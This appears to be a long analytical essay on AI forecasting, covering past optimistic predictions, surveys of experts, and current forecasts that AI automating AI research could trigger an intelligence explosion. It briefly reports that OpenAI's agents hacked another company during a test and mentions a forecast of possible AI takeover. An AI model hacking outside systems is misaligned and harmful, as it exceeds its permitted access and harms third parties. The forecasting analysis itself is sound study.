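Forecasts that always put AI the same number of years away are not necessarily foolish. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI has a 2.3 percent chance of arriving in any given year. AI then has an even chance of arriving within thirty years, and if it hasn't arrived after a decade, it still has an even chance of arriving within the next thirty. The forecaster has ignored any evidence about progress from that decade, but has not made an error of logic.

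### Do forecasters expect it in their own lifetimes?

Another popular claim is that forecasters expect technologies that could save them to arrive just before they would otherwise die. Pattie Maes of MIT once compared people's public predictions of when humans would copy their minds into computers. Each predicted date reportedly fell around the year the forecaster would turn seventy, but nobody kept the data.

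Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the forecasts they collected. Only 12 of these (22 percent) predicted AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a second test, which found almost no correlation (−0.017) between forecasters' ages and how long they expected to wait for AI. If hope of survival drove the dates, older people should have predicted much shorter waits. That hope may still drive forecasts of mind copying, which would save a life more directly than human-level AI.

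### The optimism of 1956 to 1973

Muehlhauser's study of the original texts of past AI forecasts changes the usual story of repeated hype. Excitement about general machine intelligence peaked between 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, and about 1973. The next boom, in the early 1980s, was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to a narrow task. One of them configured computer orders and saved its owner an estimated $40 million a year. The study's collection contains only three individual forecasts of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, all based on extrapolating computer power.

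In 1957, Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* dates the fulfilment of this forecast to 1997, forty years later, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Many early researchers had thought that a program that mastered chess would reveal the principles of all intelligent behaviour, but Deep Blue won largely by searching enormous numbers of positions and could do almost nothing else.

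The most extreme quotation of the period is less reliable. In November 1970, *Life* magazine reported that Marvin Minsky expected "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. According to the article, the machine would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months and have incalculable powers a few months later. Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal.

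There are good reasons to believe him. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with the reporter, Brad Darrach, said that the article described demonstrations that never took place. The article also misspelled the name of the robot it was about, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that the robot could explore the Moon for months when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Even so, the MIRI database included the article, and Grace found Darrach's entry under "expert authority".

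Minsky was not cautious, though. In 1961 he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime" (he died in 2016), and in 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially" solved within a generation. He later said that he had accepted his colleague John McCarthy's estimate of four to four hundred years, but the earliest record of this that Muehlhauser found is from 1981.

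Other scientists were never convinced. At a 1961 discussion, McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs. When Minsky offered bets on what an IBM computer would eventually read, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised the field's methods in a report for RAND, and Muehlhauser judges him largely right, for roughly the right reasons. Armstrong and colleagues point out that it would have been hard to know in advance that Dreyfus was right, because by every reasonable standard the scientists who planned the Dartmouth workshop should have been more reliable than an outsider like him.

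### Who gets asked?

A 1972 survey shows how misleading famous quotations can be. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence estimated when computers would reach adult human level. About 27 percent expected this within twenty years, 32 percent in twenty to fifty, and 42 percent in more than fifty. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* says almost all of them expected it to take more than twenty years, which is hard to reconcile with the 27 percent.

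*Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) notes that the median choice was fifty years, or 2022, which was further ahead than in most later surveys. The form seems to have offered nothing between twenty and fifty years, so someone who thought thirty-five may have picked fifty. Nobody asked how confident the respondents were. But 63 people answered the question, while the MIRI collection has only eleven other forecasts from before 1980. When Grace wrote, nearly three-quarters of the answers could still come true. The fifty years have since passed, so only the 42 percent who chose more than fifty years could still be right.

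AI Impacts made seven comparisons between surveys and public statements by similar people. In three of them, the survey's median date was 7 to 23 years later than that of the statements, and in the other four it was about the same. The difference probably arises because people with exciting views publish them, while a survey also reaches colleagues who would never have volunteered a date.

Muehlhauser also found that 46 of the collection's 65 forecasts come from three groups: the earliest AI scientists (5), a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s (18), and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012 (23). The futurists shared mailing lists and read one another's work, so their dates are not independent. A search that started in another community might have found a different pattern.

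### When experts expected too little

Recent forecasts often err the other way, by underestimating progress. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. In late 2025 it asked about a set of hard programming problems called LiveCodeBench Pro. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 percent of them in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

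A reader of the post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and the forecast of 14 percent amounts to about two, so the conclusion depends on three extra problems. But results from a large tournament the institute ran in 2022 support it. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* scores 38 of the tournament's questions. Language models did significantly better than forecasters had expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and superforecasters underestimated them most.

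A third case comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The panel predicted how long a software task, in hours of skilled human work, the best AI system would be able to complete 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026. The best system was at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four-fifths of the growth the median expert expected had appeared in under three weeks.

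Surveys of AI researchers were slower to change. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the median respondent gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task within forty years. When respondents were asked instead for the probability that this would happen within forty years, the median answer was 30 percent. The dates below for the AI Impacts surveys combine both kinds of answer.

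| Survey | Even chance of human-level AI | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | 2050, if it comes before 2100 | 24 |

The forecast date hardly changed for six years, then moved thirteen years earlier in a single year, after the release of ChatGPT. If experts always expected AI to be the same number of years away, the date would have moved a year later every year. The institute's definition of human-level AI differs from that of AI Impacts, so the last row doesn't show that experts have become more cautious again.

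The dates are also rough. In 2023, the researchers who gave 2047 as the even-chance date for machines outperforming people at every task gave 2116 for machines being able to do every human job. A machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do their jobs, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had not worked out either answer carefully.

The 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrower tasks, and Levermore (2023) checked them in February 2023. He estimated that the experts had expected about nine to be feasible by then, and he counted ten. Their Brier score was 0.21, better than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50 percent every time, and it would have been worse if all their dates had been 20 percent earlier or later. They were about right on the overall pace but misjudged some of the individual tasks. AI wrote good Python code sooner than they expected,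 but it still couldn't beat the best players at the video game Angry Birds, which they had given an even chance of happening by 2020.

Judged by later results, the forecasts look more like underestimates. The experts gave AI only a 10 percent chance of winning the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for North American students, by 2031, and an even chance by 2051. In November 2025 DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, though not under contest conditions. The best student scored 90.

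### Can both errors be real?

The early optimists and the recent experts were forecasting different things. Simon and Minsky expected machines to match people in general ability within a few decades. The recent experts underestimated scores on particular tests, mostly when forecasting a few years ahead. Someone in 1990 who expected a computer chess champion in 2010 would have been too pessimistic about chess, but could still have been right that human-level AI was a long way off. Developers also work towards well-known tests, so scores can rise faster than general ability.

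Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between "grind" and "insight" helps explain the early failures. People can often predict how long a large amount of familiar work will take, but not when someone will have a new idea. Forecasters who expected AI as soon as computers matched the brain's speed were treating it as grind, usually without showing that no new ideas were needed. By Albright's count, computing forecasts from the same era did well when they depended only on cheaper hardware.

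Recent underestimates of progress are also easier to see than recent overestimates. A forecast that a milestone will arrive in 2030 can be proved too late within a month, if the milestone is reached, but can't be proved too early until 2030 has ended. This is the opposite of the bias in the sample of failed forecasts, where the overoptimistic ones came due first. It affects the 2022 tournament less if the questions there had fixed closing dates, and experts underestimated progress in that tournament too.

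The forecasts do not share one error that a single rule could correct. Adding twenty years to every date, for example, would have improved Simon's chess forecast but made the 2016 experts' Putnam forecast worse. The forecasts of human-level AI in the surveys of 2016 to 2026 cannot be checked yet. Recent results show that experts underestimated how fast AI would pass certain tests, but not whether 2047 or 2050 is too late a date for human-level AI.

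## What do today's forecasts of AI automating AI research rest on?

Today's forecasts of AI automating AI research rest on a model of how fast software improves once AI does the research, and on figures that mostly come from inside two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. These forecasts are the closest to Good's intelligence explosion. Their dates are much nearer than those from most surveys of AI researchers, which have asked when machines will match people at everything.

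### The dates and their conditions

In autumn 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said on a livestream that the company expected AI to do the research of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028, as The Information reported. In September 2026, OpenAI declared that it had met the first of these goals. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system due in 2028 would also set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026), though OpenAI still wants people to supervise it.

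*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives a more tentative date. It says some extrapolations suggest AI will do research projects lasting months by mid-2028, but it gives no date for an explosion. Its 22 authors include Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

The AI Futures Project, a research group, makes bolder forecasts. In 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research begins a runaway acceleration in 2027. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They define its arrival as the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers without AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz,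 in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks 2027 is slightly too early to be the most likely year.

| Forecaster | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher under human supervision | By March 2028, as a target |
| Chan and colleagues | AI does research projects that take people months | By mid-2028, on some extrapolations |
| Lifland and colleagues | A superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
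| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35 to 65 percent before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | A superhuman AI researcher | Under 50 percent in 2027, but likely something close by the end of 2028 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert forecast human-level AI for 2050. AI that can do all white-collar work is similar to human-level AI, so different definitions explain only part of the gap between the forecasts.

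Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much, and Mowshowitz's 2028 forecast also applies only if there is no slowdown. That condition may not hold. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after discovering in July 2026 that its agents had hacked another company during a test, and Anthropic's chief executive has since called for the industry to slow down. If companies or governments do slow the work, a missed date would not show whether the forecast was right.

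But partial restrictions may slow research less than they seem to. When OpenAI tightened the rules for its most advanced class of model in August, the computing power used for one kind of training on that class fell 59 percent within a week. Researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85 percent of the drop.

### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

The proposed feedback loop runs through software, meaning the algorithms, data and training methods used to build AI. Better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which then improve the software further. Companies can use an improved system for research almost immediately, whereas better chips must first be manufactured.

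In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought analysed this loop with a single number, r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If S is the level of software and E the total effort, then S = E^r.

Suppose that AI does all the research, that the number of chips is fixed, and that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much work. The effort added each year is then proportional to S, so in suitable units:

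dE/dt = S, which gives dS/dt = r·S^(2 − 1/r)

This is the growth law dx/dt = c·x^p with p = 2 − 1/r. A fixed number of human researchers would give p = 1 − 1/r, so automating the research raises the exponent by one. Growth is faster than exponential if r is above 1, while each doubling takes longer than the last if r is below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | First doubling | Fifth | Tenth |
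|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6 months | 20 months | About 7 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 6 months | 3.8 months | 2.1 months |
| 1.9 | 6 months | 1.6 months | About 10 days |

The last two rows use the lowest and highest values of r among the central estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill drew from the history of three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. The result depends heavily on both r and the starting pace. In the example above, a tenfold speed-up takes 19 months at r = 1.9 but about four years at r = 1.2. Chan and colleagues warn that the estimates rely on limited data and simplified models, and that r may fall once researchers have found the easiest improvements.

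Ideas can get harder to find even when r is far above the threshold, as Bloom and colleagues' figures for computer chips show. Research effort rose about 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times. That makes r roughly 5, even though each researcher achieved much less than before. Chip progress still did not run away, because people did the research and better chips did not produce more people. The AI forecasts therefore depend at least as much on machines taking over nearly all the research work as on the value of r.

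### Do experiments need more computers?

Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, a leading company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. But these AI researchers would compete for the chips they need to test their ideas, and automating research doesn't by itself add more chips.

In 2025, Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI laboratories to study whether extra labour can make up for scarce computing power. They concluded that it can if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, it can't, and an explosion driven by software alone is impossible. Both assumptions have some support. Companies already use small models to predict the behaviour of much larger ones, but researchers learn little about the largest models from some methods that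 work at small scale.

Whether progress speeds up or fades depends heavily on how much weight labour has relative to computing power. If the two matter equally, so that research output is the square root of their product, a thousand times more labour speeds up research only about 32-fold. With the number of chips fixed, only half of r then counts towards the loop, so the range from 1.2 to 1.9 shrinks to between 0.6 and 0.95, and progress would fade at every value in it. If labour had a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.5, the range would be 0.96 to 1.52, mostly above 1. To estimate the real weight, outsiders would need to know how companies divide their research spending between staff, experiments and AI agents. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report this.

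Training time could also be a limit, since a leading model can take three months or more to train. Companies can partly get around this by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, though nobody knows how much that will help. When the AI Futures Project added training time to its forecasting model in August 2026, very fast intelligence explosions became less likely in its forecasts.

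Data may also run short, because at the current pace of progress the supply of new text on the internet will be too small after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can learn from their own attempts because a program can check the answers. AI research has many such tests, which is one reason to expect it to be automated before most other work. But a quick test of whether a model got better at programming is easier to design than a test of whether a research direction is worth a year's work.

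### How much of the research does AI do?

Anthropic rates how much of its research and engineering its Claude models "lead", meaning Claude does the work and people supervise it at a high level. Chan and colleagues report that, by the company's index, this share rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. However, Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The share could also rise without AI replacing anyone. If people do 100 tasks and agents add 35 small ones that nobody would have bothered with before, AI leads 26 percent of the tasks and people do as much as ever. It is hard for outsiders to judge whether this happened at Anthropic.

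OpenAI measures effort instead. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. A day of agent time may achieve much less than a day of a researcher's time. Among the tasks agents completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but OpenAI notes that they also had many more chips.

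Code is easier to count. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) inferred that coding agents had at least doubled a researcher's total output. For example, if coding has a weight of one-third in research output and everything else stays the same, eight times the code multiplies output by the cube root of eight, which is two. Kwa assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

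Whole research projects are a better test, though there are few of them. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops usually have lower standards than the conferences that host them, and one accepted paper doesn't show how often the system succeeds. AI's research judgement may lag behind its programming, since people still set the priorities at OpenAI. But in some situations AI is already better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work.

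### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

None of these measures gives the speed of progress. METR tried to estimate it at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, using internal data and about 15 interviews. It published its report on 5 November.

METR's main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR put the pace at about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI but called that figure very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a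 la IA* (2026).

If AI caused 80 percent of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it multiplied the pace by about 1.7. Anthropic had earlier found no sustained doubling of its pace attributable to AI, and 1.7 is still below 2. But Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report alongside Anthropic's safety policy and thought the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

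The estimate could be too high, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and METR acknowledges that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Nobody can rerun the year at Anthropic without AI, so the 80 percent is a judgement. But in informal polls, Anthropic employees using its best internal model reported being on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gave these answers little weight, and the gap between 12 and 2 shows how much larger gains in individual productivity can be than the resulting gains in finished models.

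Even if the doubling is real, it would not show that runaway progress has begun. Epoch's index is roughly logarithmic, and METR compared two slopes on it, so the result could be a single shift from one exponential growth rate to a faster one.

Anthropic's stock of chips was also still growing, and METR ruled out only an acceleration in that growth. Its result therefore doesn't meet Cunningham and colleagues' test, which requires progress to speed up with every outside input held fixed. Earlier in 2026, they judged that the feedback was not yet strong enough for this. Chan and colleagues, citing their work, add that newer systems are probably getting close.

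METR saw no major bottleneck for the next twelve months in algorithms, data or computing power for experiments. If that is right, it weakens the argument that scarce chips will limit the gain. But METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the investigation, and Anthropic removed the analysis from the public version.

Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and it cut most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to say exactly how much. The Associated Press reporters Chan and Huamani write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development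 amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it access to their models. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so it had a commercial interest in looking fast, but also in looking safe.

### From a speed-up to a date

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier models had. By spring 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, had moved his median estimate for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

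In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, introduced a simpler method. They took the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, subtracted 1, and assumed that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's estimates were:

1. AI makes programmers 2 times as fast, so the remainder is 1.
2. The remainder doubles every five months.
3. At 20 times as fast, with a remainder of 19, a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI.

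Getting from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. That date depends strongly on the starting figure. Kokotajlo took 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value, based on an earlier METR study. Starting there requires almost nine doublings and gives 2030.

The doubling time came partly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, in which the reported speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. That rise alone would imply a doubling time of two months, which Kokotajlo lengthened to allow for an unusually strong model and for the views of colleagues. But the 1.25 is the median of a group picked for heavy use of AI and the 4 is a geometric mean, so some of the rise could come from comparing different people and different averages.

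The same update found that actual progress was 70 to 90 percent as fast as in AI 2027. Three months later, after METR's report, the group concluded that AI's contribution was five months ahead of the scenario. That contribution was much larger than the group's own model had predicted. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI by November 2026 below 4 percent.

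Lifland and colleagues responded by keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. In those, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The median was later when they also required a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The group tried to find out why its model had failed but reached no firm conclusion. This weakens the February date, because the runs that matched METR's estimate may have done so for the wrong reasons.

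Better methods or more data could still support 2027, and one of the simple extrapolations reaches that date without assuming further acceleration. But several of the inputs come from the same company. The group names METR's report as the biggest reason for its change of view. Mowshowitz had already moved towards earlier dates and changed his mind only a little. According to him, the AI researcher Paul Christiano also revised his predictions after the report and now expects very rapid progress, with a possible takeover by AI within six to twelve months. These three forecasts therefore provide little independent support for one another.

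### What the sceptics can see

Sceptics can point to research work that AI still can't do. According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days. They add that high benchmark scores don't always mean higher productivity in real work. But OpenAI found that, between January and July, agents became more successful at the tasks its researchers gave them. It used an AI classifier to judge success.

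Outsiders also can't reproduce METR's main finding. As Mowshowitz admits, anyone who looks only at released models can argue that the pace changed just once, with a jump at Anthropic's Mythos model. The acceleration becomes clear only when the data include three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Estimates of the acceleration have also risen as newer models were added, from at least 1.5 in one of Anthropic's technical reports to 1.7 in the next and 1.9 in METR's. All three fall within METR's confidence interval, so they don't show that the pace is still rising.

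The choice of method matters even with public models. A company that releases models more often can appear to progress faster, because its records arrive in smaller steps. Epoch AI deals with this in one of its tests by drawing a line between successive records. It also compares several possible curves, starting with a constant rate of progress, instead of assuming that progress is accelerating and measuring by how much.

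### The marks

Outsiders can test released models and check whether a date has passed. They can't check Anthropic's 26 percent, OpenAI's ratio of agent to human time, the scores of unreleased models or how much computing power goes into experiments. METR saw much of this at Anthropic, but no comparable outside estimate exists for OpenAI.

| Mark | Score in December 2026 | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
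| Capability | Partial | AI does many research tasks under direction, but no known system replaces a company's researchers |
| Date | Open for 2027 and 2028 | OpenAI's goal of a research intern by September 2026 is a hit only by the company's own measurements |
| Mechanism | Partial | METR attributes most of Anthropic's speed-up to AI, but the public can't see the main evidence |
| Loop | Partial so far, and open | Progress at Anthropic has probably sped up once, while its computing power kept growing; nobody has measured what would happen with a fixed number of chips |
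| Consequences | Open | Researchers use AI mainly as an assistant, and years of progress have not shrunk to months |

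## Should past false alarms lower the probability of an AI intelligence explosion?

Good's machine did not arrive by 2000, the world's population did not become infinite in November 2026, and nobody has built Drexler's assembler. Many people conclude that the latest forecast, of AI that speeds up its own development, will fail too. Their argument goes:

1. Forecasts of runaway technology have failed again and again.
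2. The forecast of an AI intelligence explosion belongs with them.
3. A new forecast deserves roughly the success rate of the group it belongs to.
4. An AI intelligence explosion is therefore improbable.

Premise 1 holds up well, since no forecast of a runaway has come true so far. That could change, because Vinge's wider window stays open until 2030 and Kurzweil's until 2045. But we know of these forecasts because people kept quoting them, so the sample is not a fair one. Several of the forecasters also borrowed from one another, which matters a good deal when the argument is put into numbers.

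### How many failures are there?

Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to turn a run of failures into a probability. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that each trial has the same unknown chance of success, p, and that before the first trial every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is the average of p, weighted by how well each value fits the failures:

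∫p(1 − p)^n dp / ∫(1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 2)

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) explains this as an ordinary success rate with two imaginary trials added, one success and one failure.

Adams, the knowledge-doubling curve, von Foerster, Toffler, the Ad Hoc Committee, Drexler, Good and Vinge account for eight failed forecasts, if Vinge's 2023 date counts as a failure. Laplace's rule of succession then gives the next such forecast a 1 in 10 chance of being right. But the first four all extended a curve of past growth, the committee and Drexler relied on machines that make goods, and Good and Vinge relied on machines that design better machines. If each group counts as one idea, only three ideas have failed, and the chance rises to 1 in 5.

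If recent progress in AI research is five times more likely when an explosion is coming than when it isn't, that progress multiplies the odds behind these figures by five. Odds of 1 to 9 (10 percent) become 5 to 9, or about 36 percent, and odds of 1 to 4 (20 percent) become 5 to 4, or about 56 percent. The ratios in the table are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

| Independent failures | Laplace's rule alone | If the evidence is half as likely | Five times likelier | Twenty times likelier |
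|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 11% | 56% | 83% |
| 8 | 10% | 5% | 36% | 69% |
| 20 | 5% | 2% | 19% | 49% |

Two people can therefore agree on how strong the same evidence is and still give probabilities on opposite sides of 50 percent, because one counts eight separate failures and the other counts three.

The result also depends on the reader's starting probability. A reader who applied Laplace's rule to Adams's forecast in 1904 would have given it an even chance, and eight failures cut that by four-fifths, to 1 in 10. A more sceptical reader might have started at 1 in 100. In the version of the rule that Davidson prefers, the same eight failures cut that by less than a tenth, to 1 in 108. Evidence that is five times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't then raises it to between 4 and 5 percent. A reader who ends up near 1 percent is therefore relying mostly on doubts they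 would have had without the record of failures.

### What could the failures have shown?

Laplace's rule treats all failures as equally good tests, but these were not. A failure counts against a claim only to the extent that it was less likely if the claim is true than if it is false.

The absence of a runaway by 1970 is almost no evidence against the claim that machines able to do all AI research would set off an explosion. In 1964 the most advanced factories ran machine tools from punched tape. Those tools were not going to start a runaway whether the claim is true or false, so the absence of one was practically certain either way. Good's missed date is no evidence against the claim either. There were no ultraintelligent machines in 2000, so the year would have provided no evidence about what they do even if he had never published.

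A few of the old cases involved real feedback loops, so their outcomes are evidence. Von Foerster's population loop ran for centuries and stopped when richer parents chose smaller families, which is evidence that people can break a loop before it reaches any physical limit. Eurisko did rewrite its own rules. Suppose a program like it had a 20 percent chance of taking off if explosions are easy, and no chance otherwise. Its failure would then lower the probability that explosions are easy from 50 to 44 percent. That is a small update, and 20 percent is a high estimate for a program that ran on 1981 computers.

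Doubters can fairly reply that the Ad Hoc Committee thought the computers of 1964 were enough, though it is easy to see now that they were not. In 2046 people may find it just as obvious that the language models of 2026 could never have started a runaway. The past failures are therefore fairly strong evidence that forecasters are bad at telling when a technology has become sufficient to start one.

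But distrust of the forecasters only justifies ignoring their forecasts. If someone's announcements carry no information, a listener should return to the probability they would have given without them, and has no reason to go below it. Similarly, a broken smoke detector that goes off every night provides no evidence either way about whether there is a fire.

### Which past cases resemble this one?

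Premise 2 puts the AI forecast in a reference class, and most of the published dispute is about which class to choose. People take what psychologists call the outside view when they estimate from how similar cases turned out and ignore the details of their own. Such estimates are often accurate. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, as they said they usually did.

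Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who co-founded the Singularity Institute, reports in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) that a contributor to LessWrong dismissed the singularity altogether. The contributor classed it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, "be it good or evil", which had an alleged success rate of zero.

Robin Hanson also argued from the outside view, but he chose a different reference class and got almost the opposite answer. He compared doubling times across eras. Animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the number of human hunters every 230,000 years and the number of farmers every 860 years, while the industrial economy now doubles about every 15. *How Many Singularities Have There Been?* (2008) quotes his 2008 article as saying that each new era grew between 60 and 250 times as fast as the last. Another jump of that size would cut the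 doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. Yudkowsky gives Hanson's own extrapolation as one to two weeks, and growth at either rate would be an explosion by any ordinary standard.

The long record of growth gives some support for a runaway, but little for one in 2027. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) put the change to a faster mode roughly another century and a half away. In a later conversation with AI Impacts, he thought AI was probably at least a century off and saw nothing to distinguish the current boom from earlier ones. His data are also thin, because he extrapolates from only three jumps and combines brain size, the number of hunters and economic output, which are different quantities.

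Yudkowsky called this kind of argument "reference class tennis". He wrote that he could instead group self-improving AI with the origin of life and the arrival of human design, two changes after which almost nothing went on as before. His main objection was that the outside view has worked for predictions about things like students' homework, where the new case is as similar to the many past cases as they are to one another. He compared such cases to repeated draws from one barrel. In his view, agriculture and self-improving software don't come from the same barrel, so the outside view's success with homework doesn't justify ignoring all other arguments about AI.

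Hanson replied in the comments that he had never asked anyone to stop. He thought Yudkowsky's arguments were weak because they relied on poorly grounded abstractions, such as "intelligence" and "self-improving", and that people should ask how well others had done with the same abstractions. This is a better use of the record than counting failed predictions, because it checks a particular way of reasoning. Good and Vinge both reasoned this way and got their dates wrong, though their inference that a superhuman machine would lead to an explosion has never been tested.

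Early in their long 2008 debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed an imaginary company, UberTool, that claims it will soon be able to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the claim had even a tiny chance of being true. Yudkowsky answered that the company would have to be doing something on the scale of the invention of animal brains. Both thought the evidence would have to be exceptional, but they disagreed about whether AI would supply it.

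*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) argues that Moore's law is a poor guide to progress once machines do the research. It applies a 1976 warning from the economist Robert Lucas that patterns in past data can break down when a policy changes, because people then behave differently. Moore's law describes how fast human engineers improved chips while thinking at human speed. If the engineers were minds running a million times faster, few people would expect the next doubling to take just as long. But the argument doesn't show how much faster progress would be, since fast engineers would still have to wait for factories and experiments.

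In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use another reference class, comparing AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but took decades. They distinguish inventing new methods from building products and from adoption, and they expect adoption to stay slow because workplaces, laws and habits change slowly. Factories took decades to gain much from electric power because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will suddenly transform the whole economy. It is a weaker reason to doubt a self-improvement loop inside an AI company, which can use a new model for research almost immediately.

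### Counting years instead of forecasts

Davidson estimated the probability of artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human at no greater cost. He counted years of research, which avoided the problem of who had predicted what. AI research began in 1956, so by the end of 2020 it had gone 64 years without producing AGI. Laplace's rule then gives a 20 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

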